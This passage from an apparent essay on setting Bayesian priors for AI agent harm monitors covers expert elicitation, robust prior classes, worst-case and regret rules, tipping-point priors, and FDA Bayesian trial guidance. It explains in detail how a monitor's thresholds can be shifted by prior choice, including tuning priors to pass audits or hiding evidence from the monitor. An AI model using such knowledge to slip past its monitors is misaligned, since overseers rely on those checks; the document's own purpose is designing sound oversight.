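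The team should leave out models it considers indefensible rather than keep them at a token weight. This is sensible, but it gives the team a lot of power over the prior. Suppose the defensible estimates for a kind of deletion average 1 in 1,000 and one dissenting expert estimates 1 in 10. Giving the dissenter a weight of 1% roughly doubles the prior, while excluding the dissenter's estimate as indefensible leaves it at 1 in 1,000.

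The NRC admits that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range. It relies instead on the process and on an independent panel, which reviews the work throughout and must confirm in writing that the team considered the evidence fairly. The panel can catch a neglected model or a badly explained weight, but it can't tell whether the final probability is right.

Experts may drift towards a convenient answer if they know what level of shaking a reactor's design can withstand. The NRC's guidelines therefore advise showing early results on a relative scale, so that the team can see which assumptions matter but not whether the plant would pass. This precaution would transfer well to harm monitors, whose panels could work without knowing how many interruptions each prior would cause.

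### Elicitations about AI risk

The best-known elicitation about AI, now mainly of historical interest, is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on particular risks, who spent months estimating the chances of various catastrophes and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%, a gap that their discussions did little to close.

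Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since worked like seed questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. But when the institute checked all the questions that had come due, neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and people's accuracy did not predict their views on extinction, so the results don't help in choosing between the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

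The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, and in 2025 it published a study of biological risk with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most participants expected that to take until after 2030, but testing found that a model had already done it. The organisers had asked about the risk separately from the date, so the 1.5% estimate was still usable after the date forecast proved wrong.

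For cyberattacks, the most detailed work comes from the non-profit SaferAI. A pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one measure of AI ability to one component of risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues then modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They divided each into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage. For one kind, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they used the IDEA protocol to ask experts how each component would change as AI solved harder test problems. They approached 43 experts, and nine accepted.

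The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the AI became more capable. One expert's figure for attacks with AI help was a third of their figure without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied by expert, from 0.08 to 0.8, so some adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did.

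To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues picked an expert at random, drew every component from that person's distributions, and repeated this many times. This is equivalent to averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights. As in the three-expert example, a few very high outcomes pulled the average up, so the average total risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

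### Language models as experts

The ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, so asking people about all nine attacks would have taken a very long time. Murray and colleagues instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary experts and had it answer as each of them. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Claude sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although the researchers had told it in the prompt that the more capable AI could also do everything the weaker one could.

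The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but that is weak evidence that they were right. They share one model's training, and probably its mistakes, so averaging their estimates won't cancel errors as well as averaging those of independent people. A human expert reviewed all the model's estimates to remove implausible ones. This helps, but someone who reviews thousands of numbers may tend to accept those that merely look reasonable.

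Other researchers ask language models for priors directly. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes giving a model the details of a planned study and asking for suitable distributions. *AutoElicit* (2024) merges several distributions from a model into one. *LLM-BI* (2025) reports that a model turned plain-English beliefs into priors that led to almost the same conclusions as hand-written ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because even different priors lead to similar conclusions when data are plentiful. The paper also reports that repeating the request could produce a different prior.

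A probability from a language model also needs a weight relative to real data. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) treats it as a number of imaginary observations, α, which the developer chooses. For a harm rate,

**estimate = (α × model's probability + harmful cases) / (α + all cases)**

If the model's answer is 1 in 1,000, setting α to 1,000 gives a Beta(1, 999) prior, and setting it to 100 gives Beta(0.1, 99.9). A company could publish the model, the prompt and the answer, and its choice between these two values of α would still change the estimate ninefold after 10,000 clean actions.

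If the same language model supplies the prior and then judges the commands, its general assumption that deletions are safe could enter the calculation twice, once in the prior and again in its assessment of the evidence.

### Experts on a harm that has never happened

Space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger broke up in 1986. In the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. The 24 safe flights could not settle which estimate was right, because they were only about 1.3 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers'. The fleet eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights.

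Nobody in that dispute had experience of losing a shuttle, but the engineers had experience of its parts. This suggests that a person can count as an expert on an unprecedented harm if they have a good record of judging the steps that lead to it, which seed questions can test. It is also a reason to prefer Murray and colleagues' step-by-step models to a single question about catastrophe.

Experts can divide the risk of an unrecoverable deletion into steps in the same way. Suppose 1 folder in 100 contains links that lead outside the project, the agent follows such links 1 time in 10, and 1 time in 10 the files behind them have no backup. The chance of harm is then 1 in 10,000. Engineers can check the first and last figures against company records and the second by running the agent on a disposable machine. But errors multiply. If each figure is half its true value, the result is an eighth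 of the true rate. The steps may also be connected, for example if projects with messy links tend to have poor backups. Murray and colleagues handle this by asking for the chance that each step succeeds given that the one before it did.

Dividing up the harm works only for routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that where past data are scarce or absent, assessors give a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a precise probability. A band avoids false precision, but someone still has to choose a point in it before a guardrail can use it. If the band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the cost ratio is 1/100, the monitor would allow a deletion in a folder with outside links if it used the low end and block the deletion if it used the high end.

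## Testing a decision against many priors

If every prior in a band leads to the same decision, nobody has to choose among them. Robust Bayesian analysis tests for this. The analyst replaces the single prior with a prior class, a set of priors that all count as admissible, updates each one on the same evidence, and reports the range of answers. If the whole range falls on one side of the blocking threshold, the dispute about the prior doesn't affect whether that command is blocked.

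Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Berger took it up because, as he argued in 1984, nobody can state a prior without error, least of all in a limited time (recounted in Watson and Holmes, *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, 2014). An engineer who puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 seldom has a reason for choosing that figure over 1 in 900.

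The other main source is Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which developed a theory of sets of probabilities in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. It also reports a distinction that Walley stressed, between a correct probability that nobody knows and a case where no single probability is correct. The harm rate of deletions on one company's servers may be a correct but unknown probability, in which case more logging will narrow the set. More logging may not help with a disagreement about which reference class to use, because there may be no single correct probability to find.

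### Mixing in a different prior

The best-known prior class is ε-contamination, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied in detail. It contains every prior of the form

**prior = (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior**

Here ε is the share of the base prior that the analyst thinks could be wrong. Drug trials use mixtures of a similar form.

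For example, the deletion command might have a base prior of 0.1%, with ε set to 1%. If the other prior puts the probability of harm at 0, the mixture is 0.99 × 0.1%, or 0.099%. If it puts the probability at 1, the mixture is 0.099% + 1%, or about 1.1%. With the usual likelihood ratio of 20 for outside links, the posterior ranges from 1.9% to 18%, so a 5% threshold would block the command under some priors and allow it under others.

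The range is uneven because a 1% contamination can lower the prior by only a hundredth of its value but can raise it elevenfold. Harm is so rare that an added 1% is large by comparison. To keep the whole range below 5%, ε would have to be under about 0.16%, and few people could say whether their doubt about a prior is nearer to 1% or to 0.1%. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) defines two other classes that express doubt differently. A total-variation class limits how many percentage points any probability can move, and a density-ratio class limits how far the odds can move.

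| Prior class around a base prior of 0.1% | Range of priors | Range of posteriors, likelihood ratio 20 | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination, ε = 1% | 0.099% to 1.1% | 1.9% to 18% | None |
| Total variation, 1 percentage point | 0% to 1.1% | 0% to 18% | None |
| Odds within a factor of 10 | 0.01% to 1% | 0.2% to 17% | None |
| Odds within a factor of 2 | 0.05% to 0.2% | 1% to 3.8% | Allow |

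### Deciding when the priors disagree

Every prior in the 1% contamination class leads the guardrail to allow a command if its likelihood ratio is below 4.7 and to block it if the ratio is above 53. Between those values, the decision depends on which prior is used, so the guardrail needs another rule. The 5% threshold corresponds to a loss of 19 units for a harmful deletion and 1 unit for a needless block.

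The worst-case rule, which statisticians call Γ-minimax, is Wald's minimax rule restricted to the priors in the class. At a likelihood ratio of 20, allowing the command has an expected loss of up to 3.5 units, and blocking it has one of at most 0.98, so the rule blocks the command. The guardrail that acts on the most pessimistic plausible theory uses a similar rule.

Minimax regret measures how much worse each action could be than the better choice under the same prior, and picks the action for which that maximum is smallest. Blocking could be up to 0.6 units worse than allowing, and allowing up to 2.6 units worse than blocking, so this rule also blocks. The two rules can give different results when the evidence is weaker. At a likelihood ratio of 8, the posterior ranges from 0.8% to 8.2%. The worst-case rule still blocks, but the largest regret is now 0.84 for blocking and 0.63 for allowing,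 so minimax regret allows the command. With these losses, minimax regret blocks when the midpoint of the posterior range is above the threshold.

| Rule | Likelihood ratio at which it starts to block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base prior alone | 53 | Ignores any doubt about the prior |
| Minimax regret | About 9 | Gives both ends of the range equal say, however far-fetched one of them is |
| Worst case over the class | About 5 | Blocks many more harmless commands |
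| Referral to a person | Asks between 4.7 and 53 | Uses people's time, and they may approve anyway |

The worst-case monitor behaves almost exactly like one with a single pessimistic prior of 1.1%, so whoever chose ε has made the monitor about ten times stricter.

Whether blocking every deletion with outside links is worthwhile depends on which prior is right. If the base prior is correct, 100 of every 100,000 deletions are harmful. The policy stops 40% of these, which saves 760 units, but it also blocks 2% of the harmless deletions, which loses about 2,000. If the true rate is 1.1%, the policy saves about 8,400 units and still loses about 2,000. The net result is a loss of roughly 1,200 units in the first case and a gain of roughly 6,400 in the second, so the policy is reasonable if the second case is at all likely and wasteful otherwise. The class of priors doesn't give a probability for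 either case.

Referring an undecided case to a person helps only if the person knows something the monitor doesn't. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a command has an 18% chance of harm, sending it to a reviewer with that refusal rate leaves an expected loss of about 3 units, plus the interruption, compared with 0.8 for blocking it. Reviewers might pay more attention if referrals were rare. A user who knows that the linked files have a backup could also settle the case in seconds, which is a reason to ask about the backup instead of asking for general approval.

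### Small changes and power-scaling

Calculating the full range of answers over a class of priors can be slow for a complicated model, so many analysts check only local sensitivity, which is how much the answer changes when the prior changes slightly. For a prior near 0.1% and a likelihood ratio of 20, a small rise in the prior raises the posterior by about 19 times as much.

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) automate such a check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. Their method raises the prior density to a power α close to 1 and rescales it. A power above 1 strengthens the prior, and a power below 1 weakens it. The method then does the same to the likelihood, the part of the calculation that comes from the data. This is roughly like adding or removing observations. The method warns the user if the posterior moves by more than 0.05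 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each doubling of α. If the posterior changes when the prior is scaled but hardly changes when the likelihood is, the data are too weak to settle the question. If it changes strongly in both cases, the prior and the data may conflict.

One of their illustrations resembles a harm monitor's situation. A researcher believes that an event happens about once in 1,000 cases, then collects 100 observations in which it never happens. These data provide little information, so the result depends on the prior. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, the estimate after 100 clean cases is 1 in 1,100, and squaring the prior changes it to about 1 in 2,100. After 10,000 clean cases, squaring the prior only changes the estimate from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 12,000, which looks reassuring.

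That reassurance is misplaced, because power-scaling can't change the first number in Beta(1, 999), which matters most after a long clean record. Squaring this prior, for example, gives Beta(1, 1997). Raising it to a power can't produce Beta(0.1, 99.9), which gives an estimate of 1 in 101,000. A uniform prior doesn't change at all when raised to a power, so the check can't detect a problem with it. Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result means only that the method found no sensitivity to this kind of change.

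The check is better at catching accidents. In one of their case studies, a model predicts body fat from 13 measurements, with the same apparently harmless prior on each measurement's effect. The check flagged the wrist. Wrists vary much less in size than abdomens, so a prior that was vague for the abdomen was quite informative for the wrist. After the researchers rescaled the priors for each measurement, the estimated effect of wrist size went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared. They also advise against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the warnings stop, which a monitor's developer would be tempted to do under pressure to pass an audit.

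### Finding the tipping point

Bayes' rule also runs backwards. Instead of choosing a prior and calculating the posterior, an analyst can start from the posterior that would change the decision and calculate the prior it requires:

**tipping-point prior odds = threshold odds ÷ likelihood ratio**

A 5% threshold means odds of 1 to 19. Dividing by a likelihood ratio of 20 gives 1 to 380, a prior of about 0.26%. People should block the deletion only if their prior is above that figure. An engineer whose prior is 1 in 10,000 and a colleague whose prior is 1 in 500 don't need to resolve their disagreement, since both should allow the deletion.

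The statistician I. J. Good proposed this approach in 1950. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) retells what may have been the first example. Someone who claims extra-sensory perception guesses random digits from 0 to 9 and gets every one right. Each correct guess is ten times as likely if the power is real. After three correct guesses, a person should still think it probably isn't real if their prior odds were below 1 in 1,000. After twenty, only someone whose prior odds were below 1 in 10^20 should still think so. Believers and sceptics would never have agreed on a prior, but each side can see what prior odds it has to defend.

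A tipping point also shows how much data would settle an argument. By the rule of three, about 1,140 comparable deletions in a row without harm would bring the upper 95% limit on the harm rate down to about 0.26%. A large company might log that many quickly.

Some statisticians object that working backwards is cheating, because it lets an analyst choose whichever prior gives the desired conclusion. Held and colleagues cite others who reply that analysts don't have to use it that way. The worry is fair, but a developer can tune a prior without this method, and a published tipping point makes the tuning easier to spot. Readers could question a prior of 0.25%, for example, if the tipping point were 0.26%. The more serious limit is that people who disagree about the prior must already agree on the threshold and the strength of the evidence. If one of them thinks the likelihood ratio is 40, their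 tipping point is 0.13%, and the disagreement is then about the evidence rather than the prior.

### The worst prior that fits the agreed facts

Safety engineers often have to approve a system that has never failed, so their conclusions depend heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, requires them to specify only a few probabilities that they can justify. It then searches all the priors consistent with those probabilities for the one that makes the system look worst.

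*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe. Its engineers designed the cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and before any road tests they are 90% sure they succeeded.

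With no deaths so far, the worst prior consistent with this puts the 90% exactly at the design goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by driving it. The prior odds that the car is safe enough are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to supply a likelihood ratio of 2.1. To a close approximation,

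**clean miles needed = ln(likelihood ratio needed) ÷ (rate to rule out − goal rate)**

which comes to 69 million. If the engineers are only 10% sure of meeting the goal, the likelihood ratio needed is 171 and the cars must drive 476 million miles. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, which used no prior, had required 275 million.

The 206-million-mile saving comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) makes the general point that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on evidence such as simulations, checks of the car's simpler safety systems, and how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be sound, though that track record is short for software built on machine learning.

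The method is easy to apply to deletions. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 deletions do harm, and its engineers aimed for 1 in a million. About 7,500 harmless deletions are enough if the engineers are 90% sure they met that goal, but it takes about 52,000 if they are only 10% sure.

The worst prior depends on the question, however. The prior that is worst for a 95% confidence limit may be too optimistic for the average harm rate, which a monitor needs as its prior for the next command. In the 10% case, after 52,000 clean deletions, the prior that was worst for the confidence limit gives an average rate of 1 in 168,000. The prior in the same class that is worst for the average gives 1 in 45,000, almost four times as high. It puts the doubt at a lower harm rate, which a long clean record has not yet made improbable. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of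 mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much a testing requirement can depend on the exact shape of a prior. They consider software that runs only on demand, such as a nuclear plant's protection system, and require a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. They then keep only the uniform prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with those three probabilities requires 46,861 tests, about ten times as many. The difference comes from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had argued for.

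The answer also depends on having enough facts. If the engineers state probabilities for only two ranges of failure rate, a single failure reduces the guaranteed reliability to zero, no matter how many other runs succeed. Under the worst prior, the software was either perfect, which the failure rules out, or almost certain to fail every time. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the zero accurately reflects how little the engineers were willing to assert. They may be right, but a regulator would learn from it only that a third fact is needed.

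All these figures also assume that the tests are independent. Salako's other work shows that small departures from independence can matter a lot. With agents, the tests are unlikely to be independent, because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake in the same week.

### Who picks the class

One objection to using a class of priors is that people who can't agree on a prior may not agree on ε either, or on what form the contamination can take. Berger and Berliner compared a class that allows any contamination with classes that allow only single-peaked ones, partly because the unrestricted class contains priors that nobody holds.

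Two classes of priors can look equally modest yet give very different ranges of estimates. One class contains every prior made by mixing 99% Beta(1, 999) with 1% of any distribution of harm rates. After 10,000 clean actions, its estimates of the chance of harm lie between about 1 in 12,200 and 1 in 10,800, a range narrow enough that most people would call the result robust. A second class contains only Beta(1, 999) and Beta(0.1, 99.9), and after the same 10,000 actions its two estimates differ about ninefold. An auditor who ran only the first test would report that the prior hardly mattered.

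*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) proves a more general version of this. If a class of priors varies only a few numbers in a standard formula, such as the average and spread of a bell curve, the usual reassuring results hold. If the class instead fixes a finite list of facts and leaves everything else open, the same kind of analysis can produce wildly different answers. In reply, *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that sufficiently small changes to a prior cause proportionately small changes to the posterior. It explains that both results can be true because the 2013 result concerns the extremes of a very large class of priors, not small changes to a single prior. Which result is relevant to a monitor depends on how the priors in dispute actually differ, and a factor of 100 between two engineers'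 priors is not a small change.

Making the class as large as possible to avoid the argument doesn't work. If the class includes every Beta prior, some priors will still put the next action's chance of harm near zero after 10,000 clean actions and others will put it near 100%, because a strong enough prior can outweigh any record. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it affects far more cases than people had realised and is hard to escape without giving up the idea that the class should contain every prior the evidence permits.

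Walley's own remedy, from 1996, was to let the mean of the Beta prior take any value but fix a + b, the number of imaginary earlier trials the prior counts as, at 1 or 2. The range of estimates then starts at 0 to 100% and shrinks as evidence arrives. After 10,000 clean actions, it runs from 0 to 1 in 10,001 if a + b is 1, and from 0 to 1 in 5,001 if a + b is 2. Both ranges include the estimates from the uniform and Jeffreys priors, so this is a large improvement on choosing between those two. Somebody still has to choose a + b, and raising it from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the top of the range.

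### When evidence widens the range

A stranger problem is dilation, in which the range of answers widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose everyone agrees that 4% of a certain kind of deletion do harm. Half of the folders have a blue label and half have a green one, but nobody knows whether the harmful deletions are all in blue folders, all in green ones, or unrelated to colour. Before looking at the label, every prior in the class gives a 4% chance of harm. After seeing either colour, the priors give chances ranging from 0 to 8%.

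With a 5% threshold, a worst-case monitor allows the deletion if it doesn't look at the label and blocks it if it does, whatever the label's colour. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. In this case, a developer could make the monitor more useful by hiding the label from it.

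Dilation requires a class of priors that allows some connection between the evidence and the harm. If engineers can show that the labels are unrelated to which files are live, the range stays at 4%. Other replies change the method of updating. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the same set of probabilities can widen under one updating rule and not under another, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) looks for rules under which it narrows. But the 2017 paper also argues that choosing an updating rule means assuming something about how the information came to be missing, so changing the rule again replaces one contestable choice with another.

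A more practical answer uses the part of the committee's beliefs that a range leaves out. No member thinks that both colours carry an 8% risk, and anyone who puts blue at 8% puts green at zero. The designer can therefore compare whole policies before the monitor sees any labels. Allowing every such deletion has an expected loss of 0.76 units under every prior in the class, and blocking every one has an expected loss of 0.96. Blocking only one colour could lose 1.26 if it is the wrong colour. Under the worst-case rule, the designer chooses to allow them all, and the monitor can keep to that policy after it sees the label.

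Judging choices one at a time causes trouble even without new evidence. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same event, offered in quick succession. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the event's probability could be anything from 10% to 80%, each bet on its own might have a negative expected value, so a worst-case rule rejects both. Elga concluded that rational people should have a single prior. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't shown that only single priors avoid the problem. Either way, a monitor that checks each command separately could block two steps of a database move that are safe together.

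### When the worst case forbids everything

A worst-case rule can also make a monitor useless. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) gives the example of a car that treats every parked vehicle as if a child behind it were about to run into the road, a rule under which traffic would never move.

A monitor can reach that state with modest assumptions. If the base prior stays at 0.1% and ε at 1%, but a harmful deletion is 100 times as bad as a needless block, then allowing a command with no suspicious features has an expected loss of 1.1 units under the most pessimistic prior in the class. Blocking it has a loss of at most 1. The worst-case monitor therefore blocks every deletion that lacks positive evidence of safety. A monitor using only the base prior would allow a command until the evidence against it reached about 10 to 1.

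For cars, the 2019 paper proposes replacing the single worst case with beliefs that depend on the situation. A child is unlikely to run into the road in the middle of the night and more likely to when other children are nearby, and the car can adjust its speed accordingly. A deletion monitor would similarly use a separate prior class for each setting. Disposable test machines would get a low base prior and a small ε, while a server that holds hospital records would get higher values for both if the logs show that deletions there go wrong more often. Each setting then needs its own evidence, and the settings with the shortest logs will need the widest classes.

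## Priors in drug approval

A company testing a new drug can propose a prior for how well the drug works, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. A favourable prior lets the company win approval with fewer patients or weaker results, so the company has a reason to ask for one. The developer of a harm monitor has a similar reason to choose a low prior for harm, because its customers then face fewer interruptions.

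The most detailed guidance for this situation is *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2026. It covers trials whose main conclusion comes from a Bayesian analysis. The FDA wrote it to meet a commitment from the last renewal of the fees that drug companies pay for reviews, and asked for comments by 13 March. The document is still a draft, and even a final version would only make recommendations. Companies could use other methods that satisfy the law.

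### What a company has to justify

The FDA wants the trial's protocol to specify and justify the whole prior before the trial begins. A prior that uses outside data needs the most justification. The company should explain why a trial without such data isn't feasible, set its rules for including studies before it searches for them, and list the sources it rejected as well as those it used. It should also report evidence that the drug might not work. In some cases the FDA sees an advantage in choosing the method without knowing the results of the earlier trials. These rules make it harder for a company to collect only the studies that favor its drug.

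The protocol also needs a success criterion, which usually has the form

**probability that the true effect exceeds a > c**

Here a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability of benefit the company has to reach. A company can choose c so that a drug with no effect would rarely pass. It can also read the posterior directly as the probability that the drug works, so a c of 98% means accepting a 2% chance that it doesn't. Or it can weigh the loss from approving a useless drug against the loss from rejecting a good one, much as the cost ratio does for a monitor. The protocol lists the prior and c separately, so a reviewer can see which of them the company has made more lenient. An outsider can't see this in a monitor that only allows or blocks.

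Before the trial, the company simulates it many times to find out how often the trial would lead to the wrong conclusion. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from the design prior, which supplies the "true" effects in the simulation. If the two are the same, the analysis prior is right by construction, as in the exploding-bandit experiment, and the simulated results will look good. The FDA therefore recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. It also wants simulations in which the new data conflict with the prior, including cases where the drug does nothing.

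After the trial, the company should supply its code and report its results under other reasonable priors and with different amounts of outside data. In its comment on the draft, the health policy institute Duke-Margolis (2026) warned that some companies can't share complete datasets or algorithms because of contracts or legal limits on data transfer. A reviewer who has the prior but not the data behind it can test other priors, but can't check whether the company built the original correctly.

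*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the industry group PhRMA objected to some of the paperwork. PhRMA argued that noninformative priors, which aim to add no outside information, contain less to justify and check. That is fair when data are plentiful. But the FDA notes that there is no single best way to construct such a prior, and that it can have a large effect when the data provide little information about an unknown. The uniform and Jeffreys priors have this effect when a monitor's record is clean.

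### Borrowing from earlier patients

Using data from earlier studies as a prior for a new one is called borrowing. Suppose 30 of 100 patients responded to a treatment in an earlier study, and a company uses this result as a Beta(30, 70) prior. In the new trial, 25 of 50 patients respond. The posterior is Beta(55, 95), and the estimated response rate is

**(30 + 25) / (100 + 50) = 37%**

The new trial alone would give an estimate of 50%. The prior pulls the estimate most of the way back to the old result because it counts as twice as many patients as the trial. A prior's effective sample size is the number of patients it counts as. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that, for a Beta prior, this is usually the sum of the two parameters. The FDA suggests comparing this number with the size of the planned trial or with the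 total information. Here the prior supplies two-thirds of the total.

A lower estimate hurts the company's case if these patients took the new drug, but helps it if they were the control group. Suppose they were controls on the standard treatment, and 25 of 50 patients on the new drug also responded, so the trial found no difference. If the company borrows data from the earlier controls and uses a uniform prior for the new drug, the estimates are 37% for the standard treatment and 50% for the drug, and the probability that the drug is better is about 95%.

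The FDA's first example of borrowing is REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of its final trial included data from an earlier, smaller trial of the same product, and the FDA approved it in 2022. In the final trial, treatment succeeded in about 71% of patients on REBYOTA and 62% on placebo. A simple calculation from those results alone gives a probability of about 92% that REBYOTA is better. The model that included the earlier data lowered the placebo estimate to about 58% and gave a probability of 99%.

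That doesn't make the approval wrong, since the earlier trial was real evidence about the same product. But it shows why reviewers need to know exactly what a company borrowed. In its comment, the American Association for Cancer Research asked the FDA how similar the two trials were, and whether the prior applied to the difference between the groups or to each group separately (AACR, 2026).

### Discounting old data

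Earlier patients may differ from new ones, so companies usually give the earlier data less weight. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1, which stays the same whatever the new trial finds. In the example, a power of ½ counts each earlier patient as half a patient. The Beta(30, 70) prior becomes Beta(15, 35), its effective sample size falls from 100 to 50, and the estimate rises from 37% to 40%.

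A robust mixture prior combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one, and Bayes' rule updates the weight on each. Suppose the company puts 80% of the weight on Beta(30, 70) and 20% on the uniform prior. If the old data apply, the chance of exactly 25 responders out of 50 is about 0.5%. Under the uniform prior it is about 2%. The odds in favour of the old data therefore fall from 4:1 to about even, and the estimated response rate is 43%.

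| Responders among 50 new patients | No borrowing | Full borrowing | Power prior, ½ | Robust mixture | Weight left on the old data in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| 25 | 50% | 37% | 40% | 43% | 51% |
| 35 | 70% | 43% | 50% | 69% | Under 0.1% |

The mixture borrows almost everything from the old data when the new data agree with them, and almost nothing when the two conflict badly. In between, the result depends on the starting weights. With weights of 50% each, 25 responders would give an estimate of 47% instead of 43%.

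The FDA describes a starting weight as the probability that the old data apply to the new patients, and admits that choosing it is the main difficulty. AACR asked for clearer expectations about fixing the weights in advance and about calculating a mixture prior's effective sample size, which changes as results arrive. The FDA recommends reporting that sample size across the whole plausible range of outcomes. It also suggests that formally eliciting experts' judgments might help to set how much to borrow from the old data. AACR asked what a company should do when its experts disagree, since the usual methods of combining experts' estimates handle disagreement differently.

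### The conventional false-positive rate

In a conventional trial, a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. This chance is called the type I error rate, and borrowing usually raises it. Suppose a trial in adults found a benefit three times as large as its standard error, a measure of random variation. The company uses this result, with no discount, as the prior for an equally large trial in children, and sets c at 97.5%. The prior alone gives a 99.9% probability that the drug works, so the drug meets the criterion before any child enrols. It would still pass if children on the drug did slightly worse than those on placebo. If the drug does nothing in children, it passes 59% of the time.

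In this example, the company could bring the false-positive rate back to 2.5% by raising c to about 99.98%. But the children's results would then have to be as strong as if the company had borrowed nothing, so a regulator that holds every trial to 2.5% removes the advantage of borrowing here.

The FDA's draft guidance would allow a company to depart from the 2.5% limit on the type I error rate, with the agency's agreement, when the prior contains real outside information. Earlier FDA guidance on adaptive trials, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Follow-up*, already called Bayesian measures more informative than the type I error rate when a trial borrows outside information, so the change is less of a break with the past than Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek claim in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. For trials with noninformative priors, the draft says only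 that the conventional limit "may be useful", though Gelman and colleagues write that the FDA still insists on it. AACR and BIO, a biotechnology industry group, asked the FDA to explain more clearly when the limit applies.

Statisticians who want to drop the limit on false positives argue that it controls the wrong probability. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* distinguishes the chance that a useless drug gets a positive result from the chance that a drug with a positive result is useless. The second depends on the base rate, as does the share of a monitor's blocks that are mistaken. If half of the drugs in final trials work, and working drugs pass 80% of the time, a 2.5% false-positive rate means that 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. That share rises to 37% if only 1 in 20 drugs works.

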